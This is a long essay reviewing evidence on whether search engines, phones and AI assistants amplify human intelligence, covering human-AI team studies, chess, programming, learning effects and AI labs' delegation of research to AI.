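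Even where the effect is real, it is weak evidence that people's memories are getting worse. Someone who doesn't bother to memorise a fact because the computer has it may still be able to. Other experiments found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better, provided that the saving was reliable. This is the sort of "husbanding" Clark had in mind, but the experiments lasted minutes in a laboratory and did not test the effects of relying on a phone for years.

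Long-term evidence is poor. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate overall effect, but it combined measures as different as mental workload, self-esteem and brain activity, so the average is hard to interpret. *Frequent internet use is associated with better episodic memory performance* (2024) found an association in the opposite direction, with frequent Internet users remembering events better. This may be because people with good memories use the Internet more.

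### Mistaking the Internet's knowledge for one's own

The evidence that searching makes people overconfident is stronger. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments in which some people looked up explanations online and others didn't. Afterwards the searchers rated themselves better able to answer unrelated questions. This held when both groups had the same content and amount of time, and even when the search turned up nothing. The searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered.

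Fisher and colleagues found that the result was not explained by participants misunderstanding the rating question. This counts against an argument that a believer in the extended mind might make, that the searchers were right because they could explain these things with a search engine to hand. Fisher has written that a flight without Wi-Fi can be an unpleasant surprise for people who are used to having the world's knowledge available.

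*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the finding across four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated themselves higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching. According to KQED, a 2021 study found that searchers also learned less than people given the information directly. This combination is bad for amplification, because people who overestimate their knowledge have less reason to check their answers, and the web searchers in Michigan got a third of their factual answers wrong.

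### Phones and attention

Adrian Ward and colleagues claimed in 2017 that a phone lowers its owner's thinking capacity just by being nearby. In two experiments with nearly 800 people, participants silenced their phones and left them on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. They then took tests that included remembering letters while doing sums. Those whose phones were in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. The claim spread widely, and the chief executive of Britannica repeated it in ThePrint's *Smartphones made us dumber, but good AI technology can fix that* as evidence that phones are "robbing us of our cognitive edge".

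A direct replication published in 2022 found no such effect, and meta-analyses from 2023 and 2024 put the average effect between zero and small. A small effect would still matter a little for Vinge's forecast, because the phone's great advantage is that it is always at hand, and an owner who avoids the effect by leaving the phone in another room loses that advantage.

In 2025 Noah Castelo, Ward and colleagues published a trial in which they asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all mobile Internet access for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the Internet on a computer. Half started immediately, and the other half waited two weeks as a comparison group. Blocking improved sustained attention on an objective test by about as much as ten years of ageing reduces it, and participants also reported better mental health.

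The results call for caution because participants knew whether their Internet was blocked, and many did not keep the block on for the full two weeks. They also spent more time exercising and seeing people in person, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the block itself. But if attention recovers in two weeks, the phone had probably distracted people without doing them lasting damage. The trial did not measure what participants could no longer do during the block, such as find their way across an unfamiliar town.

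That omission is typical, as a comparison of the main studies shows:

| Study | Assisted performance | Unaided ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 minutes per question on the web, 22 in a library | No measure |
| Jensen | Profits up 8 per cent, no unsold fish | No measure |
| Schooler and Storm | No measure | Worse recall of saved facts, if saving is reliable |
| Fisher and colleagues | No measure | Inflated confidence after searching |
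| Ward and colleagues | No measure | Small loss with a phone nearby, doubtful on later evidence |
| Castelo and colleagues | No measure | Better attention after two weeks without mobile Internet |

No study in the table measured both the gain with the tool and the loss without it in the same people, so the studies can't show whether those who gained most also lost most.

### Why national test scores don't settle it

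National test scores cover whole populations over decades, but pupils and army conscripts take the tests without a search engine. If phones had doubled what everybody could do with a phone in hand, the scores would not show it. So falling scores, which people often cite as proof that phones have made us stupid, do not measure whether people are less capable when they have their phones.

The scores measure unaided ability, but too much else changed while phones were spreading to isolate their effect. Schooling, diet, migration and the effort people put into tests can all move an average. Norwegian conscripts' intelligence scores began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s, who took the test from the mid-1990s, well before smartphones. International school results fell between 2018 and 2022, when phones were widespread, but the pandemic had also closed schools. Jensen could compare stretches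 of coast that had phones with neighbouring stretches that did not, but there is no neighbouring country without phones to compare with a national average.

IQ scores can also hide widespread gains, because test publishers periodically reset the scale so that the average is 100. If a tool made everybody cleverer by the same amount, the average after the next reset would still be 100.

### Did a phone user in 2015 outdo the experts?

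Search engines clearly pass the first test, augmentation, because people who used them found more answers, found them faster and were right more often. Licklider's estimate that preparation took up 85 per cent of his thinking time gives a rough limit on how much the extra speed could help. If a search engine had cut all of that preparation to a third, as it did for the questions in Michigan, he would have got through about 2.3 times as much work. If it had cut it to nothing, he would have got through nearly seven times as much. That would have been a wonderful improvement, but he would have been no better at the thinking itself, which took up the remaining 15 per cent of his time.

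The third test is whether the user surpasses the best unaided people across intellectual fields. By 2015 a phone user could see live traffic across a whole city, or point a camera at a foreign sign and read a translation. No expert could do the first without a device, and few could do the second in many languages. But these are narrow abilities, like a calculator's. The Kerala fishermen also did something that the most experienced skipper could not do alone, since nobody can see the prices on fifteen beaches from the sea. Their advantage was information that a radio and some helpful friends ashore could have supplied in 1993.

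Vinge wrote about users in general, so gains among top experts are not enough to fulfil the forecast. The best mathematician in the world is presumably a little better with a search engine than without one, so at least one phone user beats every unaided person at mathematics. But any useful tool, such as a better pencil, would meet that standard, and the mathematician would still be no better than other people at writing novels.

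In 2016 Hannah Semigran and colleagues at Harvard compared doctors with symptom checkers, the websites and apps that suggest a diagnosis when a user enters symptoms. On the same 45 written cases, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first 72 per cent of the time and the symptom checkers 34 per cent. A patient with a phone could have searched further and perhaps improved on the app, but would have needed to more than double its score to match the average doctor in the study.

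## Do people with AI assistants do better than either alone?

AI assistants are much better at diagnosis than the symptom checkers of 2016 were, and some outscore doctors on written cases. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex cases with either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, well above the physicians who used it.

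If Goh and colleagues had compared only the two groups of doctors, GPT-4 would have seemed to be no help with diagnosis. GPT-4's score working alone suggests that the doctors had access to good answers but mostly failed to benefit from them. Goh and colleagues thought the doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

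### The condition most studies leave out

Researchers can detect augmentation by comparing people with and without an assistant. They can detect synergy only if they also test the assistant alone, and few do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 451 experiments that compared people working with and without generative AI. Only 54 also tested the AI by itself.

Individual answers show why someone like the junior lawyer can do better with a program and still fall short of it. Suppose a radiologist and a program each judge whether there is a fracture in the same 100 scans. She gets 70 right and the program gets 85:

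| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 62 | 8 |
| Radiologist wrong | 23 | 7 |

She then looks at the program's answers and decides whether to change her own. Their answers match on 69 scans, of which 62 are right and seven are wrong, so her decisions matter only on the other 31. Suppose she accepts the program's answer on 15 of the 23 scans where it is right and she is wrong, and keeps her own on 6 of the 8 where she is right. Together they get 62 + 15 + 6 = 83. That is 13 more than she got alone, so there is augmentation, but two fewer than the program, so there is no synergy. To beat the program, she would have to settle at least 24 of the 31 disagreements correctly.

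Real doctors don't seem to be that good at settling disagreements. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician took the model's advice 64.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, the radiologist in the example would accept the program's correct answer on about 15 of the 23 scans. Even if she also resisted every wrong suggestion, she and the program would get 85 right, the same as the program alone.

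When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, the physicians accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92. At those rates, the radiologist and program would get about 82 scans right with citations and 77 without. The citations help in this example mainly because she defers more often to a program that is usually right, though they don't make her any better at spotting its mistakes.

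### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores).

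People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. This comparison slightly understates how well the combinations did, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be partly luck, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

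The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

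Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended heavily on that judgement. If they are right, this counts against Vinge's forecast, because users would have little to add once an assistant became better than them at the task.

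The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI performed worse (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19) but not reliably different from zero, since only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks. Writing and drawing include a lot of routine work that an AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

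*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same data and reached a more hopeful conclusion about explanations. It found that they were associated with positive synergy when participants also learned whether their answers had been right, and with negative synergy when they didn't. Feedback may let people learn which explanations to trust. Most of the experiments gave no feedback, so they may underestimate what people could achieve after months with the same tool, though the evidence for this is tentative.

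### Newer systems, same pattern

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was older, such as programs that sort images into categories. In their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments with generative AI, and almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis. They used AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

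People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this gap to −0.20. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the difference.

In 2024, people and AI working together did best, relative to the better of the two, when the person was better than the AI. That finding looks less secure in the 2026 data, where people gained a lot from AI that was better than they were but showed no such gain when they were better than the AI. The bird experiment may therefore be a poor guide to current assistants.

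The update has some limitations. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing small studies. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, so the experiments must lag behind the best models. That lag probably means the result overstates what people add, because a stronger model would raise the AI-alone score that a combination has to beat.

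### Doctors and forecasters

The newer medical trials designed the collaboration more carefully. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a specially configured version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first averaged 82. The average with conventional resources was 75. The AI alone scored 90, which was not significantly different from either group's average with the AI.

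That is clear augmentation and a better result than the doctors in the 2024 trial got, but it shows no sign of synergy. A trial of 70 clinicians is too small to rule out a tie with the AI, and even a tie would mean that the clinicians' time added no accuracy.

Goh and colleagues ran another trial, on treatment decisions, with 92 physicians. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, notes that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone in this trial either. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of a model for diagnosing and treating rare diseases, physicians improved substantially with the model's help but did not match the model's own score.

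Some designs prevent the AI from swaying the person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes one for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a war will end by a given date. One person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is used, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

This rule beats the AI alone only if the AI is not much more accurate than the people. Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The rule then gives the right answer with probability pa + p(p + a − 2pa). The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, and the second covers disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If the people and the AI are all right 70 per cent of the time, the rule is right 78 per cent of the time, which is synergy. If the AI improves to 90 per cent,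 the rule reaches only 87 per cent. The threshold for a, below which the rule beats the AI, is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), or about 84 per cent for people who are right 70 per cent of the time.

People and machines tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent, and that lowers the limit on what they can gain by working together. A weak partner can still help if its mistakes are different enough. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI models, where a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can add more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes.

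The survey also describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers told the assistant to be overconfident. The study did not establish why. Perhaps the assistant's facts were useful despite its tone, or talking to it made people think for longer.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams working without AI with 14 teams that could use one of four language models. It concluded that accuracy depended on the team members' own abilities and not on the model's test scores. That would be encouraging for amplification, because human ability would still matter when everybody has an assistant. But each model was used by only three or four teams, far too few to tell whether a better model would help.

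In at least one creative task, people working with AI clearly did better than AI alone. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on the experiment's similarity score, compared with 64 or 65 for groups of one kind of AI agent and 73 for groups that combined two kinds. Combining two kinds closed part of the gap, which suggests that some of the benefit came from variety and might eventually be achieved without people.

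### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing as teams, an idea Vinge proposed in his 1993 essay. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, organised the first prominent match between such teams after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), he called the format Advanced Chess and played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998, with each man using a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, so here too the tool narrowed the gap between two people.

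In 2005 ChessBase's server hosted a "freestyle" chess tournament in which players could use any help they liked. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reported that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong human partner, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points higher than the amateurs. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player 1,000 points weaker can expect to score about one point in every 300 games.

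The amateurs evidently contributed something, since their opponents had computers too. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method. This is the best evidence on record for Vinge's proposal, but it comes from one tournament, and luck can play a large part in a short knockout match.

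Even in the best years of freestyle chess, the human partner's advantage depended on how play was measured. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a 2013 chess program to grade 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and a similar number by computers playing alone in the same years. The freestyle teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

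By 2014, human-computer teams had only a small advantage over chess programs playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the score after 18 of the 29 rounds of a 30-player online tournament held that spring. The teams had won 24 games against the programs, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points.

The teams won 20 of those 24 games with the white pieces, which move first. Nickel, the tournament director, concluded that they gained mainly from preparing openings, and that their superiority almost disappeared when they gained nothing from the opening. One private program running on powerful hardware tied with the teams, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. According to Nickel, people also did harm by making mistakes in operating the software, misreading its evaluations and using up time in which a program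 playing alone would have kept calculating.

A team led by Anson Williams of England won the 2014 Freestyle Battle chess tournament with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Ten years later, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that programs had for years been too strong for human partners to help. The partner's main job had been to choose between programs when they disagreed, and Cowen reported that a program now did that as well.

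Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, shows the same decline. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, described in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how little was left for players to do. In 1996 he finished a strong tournament with nine more wins than losses, but he took the world title with two, one of which came from a clerical error. As recently as 2017 he could prepare an opening move that programs undervalued in a quick analysis, but strong events now regularly end without a win.

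Draws are ambiguous evidence because, if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, players near that level can't show that they are better than a program. Medicine and novel-writing may not have such a ceiling. Even so, the human contribution to chess lasted perhaps fifteen years after Kasparov's defeat and shrank as the programs improved, as the arithmetic of the confirmation rule predicts.

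### Programmers: faster typing, slower shipping

The programming studies mostly leave out AI working alone, because the researchers wanted to know whether a tool saves time in real jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

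This is one of the few real trials in which assistance made skilled people worse, at least in speed. It had only sixteen participants, who were working on code they already understood, so an assistant had less to teach them than it would teach a newcomer. At least as important, the participants believed the assistant had made them faster, so testimony from enthusiastic users is weak evidence of amplification.

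METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took about 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten programmers who returned from the original trial and about 4 per cent less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true gain by early 2026 was probably larger than it measured. That is plausible, but we can't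 infer it from the programmers' preference for AI, because those in the earlier trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who had not yet done so. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 per cent.

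Most of this increase did not reach people who might use the software. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 per cent rise in activity led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steps that still need people. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI is useless without extra human work, and above one, AI can largely replace that work. If the two have equal weight in the standard formula, raising the AI's contribution by 180 per cent while people work as before increases output by only 24 per cent. Unlimited AI would increase it by 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but they give a figure close to the 30 per cent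 rise in releases.

One of those human steps is checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose management had set a target of doubling output. Pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90 per cent of them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to check.

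Reviewers did not check twice as fast, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company accepted AI-written changes at the same rate as others, but this is reassuring about their quality only if the remaining checks were good enough to catch problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, gives reason to doubt that they were, citing monitoring data from 22,000 developers at firms that use software from Faros AI. These developers' individual gains persisted, but by May 2026 review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

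### Novices with expert advice

An assistant might help beginners more, because its advice is less likely to duplicate what they already know. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models and the Internet or the Internet alone. Leading models had already outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge.

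The models made no statistically significant difference to the main result. About 5 per cent of the people with a language model completed all the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of those with only the Internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It used models from mid-2025, and later ones may do better. But a model's score on a written test is a poor guide to how much a beginner can do with it when the work requires practised manual skill.

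### What happens when the assistant goes away

The evidence so far covers only how people perform with assistance. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results don't show how collaboration affects learning or the skills people keep. A few controlled studies have measured these effects directly.

In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. In mathematics lessons, some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface. Others used a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints and withheld the answers. A third group had only their textbooks and notes. Compared with that group, the ordinary chat interface raised scores on the practice problems by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent.

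All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary interface scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group. The tutor version removed most of this harm, but its users did no better than the textbook group, despite their far higher practice scores. Pupils who had used the ordinary interface did not think they had learned less.

Unlike the studies of search engines and phones, this trial measured both assisted performance and unaided ability in the same people. Assisted performance rose and unaided ability fell, as Salomon and his colleagues had warned could happen. Results from the tutor version suggest that the damage depends on the assistant's design and is avoidable. Neither version made the pupils better at mathematics than a textbook did.

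Adults learning at work seem to run a similar risk. In a 2026 experiment for the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, and those who couldn't scored 67 per cent. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code.

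These experiments show people failing to acquire a skill. There is less evidence that experienced professionals lose a skill they already have. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software for highlighting possible polyps. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

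The software was a narrow detector, much simpler than an AI assistant. The study also had no randomised control group, so a change in workload or in which patients had the software-free examinations could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only months.

Losing skill would also weaken the partnership, because people can correct an assistant only when they know better than it does. Under the confirmation rule, people who are right 70 per cent of the time can improve on an AI that is up to about 84 per cent accurate. If their accuracy slips to 65 per cent, the limit falls to about 78 per cent.

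## Are AI assistants a success of amplification or of artificial intelligence?

An assistant that raises a doctor's score has amplified the doctor. If it would have scored higher without the doctor, it is also a success for artificial intelligence. One product can count as a success for both fields, but Vinge also predicted that superhuman intelligence would be easier to reach through amplification than through artificial intelligence.

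### The easier road

Vinge bases his argument on the premises that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, that engineers can build on a human being, and that the makers of machines must first work out what people are.

The premise about machines has held up worst. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes how developers build a large computer and use it to train a modern model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They then use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to draw out abilities it already has.

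Pachocki tracks the prediction stage by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model's prediction of the next token is. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that has solved open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to choosing among about 2.1. This improvement did not require a theory of the human mind. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels.

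More data and computing power don't fully explain the progress of AI models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's models hardly improved on perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. But that was still more training, so it doesn't support Vinge's premise.

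The premise about evolution is true, but AI developers also started from the products of human intelligence, because their models learn from what people have written. Much of that text came from the Internet, the amplification project for which Vinge had the highest hopes.

Intelligence amplification assumes that engineers can build on a human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, disputed this in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He wrote that building a 747 from scratch is hard, but that it would be harder to enlarge a living bird in stages to the size and speed of a 747 without killing it. He thought it would be easier to build the 747 first and then have it, so to speak, upgrade the bird. Implants have so far fit his comparison, since the best ones restore lost abilities but would slow down a healthy person.

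Vinge expected advances in AI to help intelligence amplification, and vice versa, and AI assistants are probably the best example. His claim that amplification was an easier route than AI to superhuman intelligence looks wrong, though investors put far more money into AI, which leaves some room for doubt.

### Dividing the credit

Credit for a joint result shifts from the person to the tool as the tool improves. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to calculate each partner's share of the credit. The partners are assumed to join one at a time, and each partner's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over all possible orders.

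Suppose a person scores 40 on a test alone and 60 with a 1993 workstation, which scores 0 alone because it does nothing until somebody uses it. If the person is counted first, the person adds 40 and the workstation adds 20. If the workstation is counted first, it adds nothing and the person adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, the person contributes 50 and the workstation 10.

If an AI that scores 70 alone replaces the workstation, and the pair scores 75, the person adds 40 when joining first but only 5 when joining second, an average of 22.5. The AI adds 70 when first and 35 when second, an average of 52.5. The person's share of the credit falls from 83 per cent to 30 per cent, although the person is as able as before and the joint score is 15 points higher.

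The same sum works for the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors who used it, and for a variation on the example in which the AI can't begin without a person:

| Case | Person alone | Tool alone | Together | Person's credit | Tool's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 40 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| AI | 40 | 70 | 75 | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| AI that needs a person to start it | 40 | 0 | 75 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
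| Doctors and GPT-4, 2024 | 74 | 92 | 76 | 29 | 47 |

The method assumes that both orders deserve equal weight, which favors people. The doctors scored 16 points lower with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone, but they are still credited with 29 of the 76 points because half the calculation ignores what GPT-4 could have done without them. A positive Shapley share is therefore not evidence of synergy.

It also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, although going from 70 to 75 may be much harder than going from 0 to 40. And it divides the credit only between the partners it is given, so the engineers who trained the AI and the people who wrote its training text get none.

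The most important assumption is what the AI can do alone. An AI can score 70 on an exam without its user because somebody else has already chosen the questions. If the AI needs a person to choose the problem, its score alone is arguably 0, and the person's credit rises from 22.5 to 57.5. Choosing the problem is a large part of research, so the verdict on research assistants depends on whether the person or the AI does it.

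### How much research AI companies delegate

Two AI developers published figures in September 2026 on how much of their own research they hand over to AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic rated its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

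Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area measured had reached AL5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves at least 64 per cent on which it collaborated.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype based on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor figures like these.

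OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly notes that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend a day on work that a person would finish in a morning or not do at all.

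OpenAI acknowledged that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than one might infer from its usage figures. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

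The best later evidence is an assessment by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were still a small part.

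The estimate is uncertain for two other reasons. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

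Anthropic's employees thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and its own trial of programmers had already shown how wrong such impressions can be. But even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with a company-wide figure of 2, because the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the whole (Amdahl's law). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

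If AI made some of the work 12 times as fast and the whole process only twice as fast, it must have sped up about 55 per cent of the original work. Researchers would then spend 91 per cent of their time on the remaining 45 per cent, which AI can't yet do.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement in AI. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A document published the day before the filing said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November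 that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

So in late 2026, most of this work still fits Licklider's idea of symbiosis, in which people set the goals and judge the results. The 26 per cent that Claude leads fits less clearly, because a supervisor who steps in only when an agent goes wrong is more like the operators of the half-automated systems that Licklider did not consider symbiotic.

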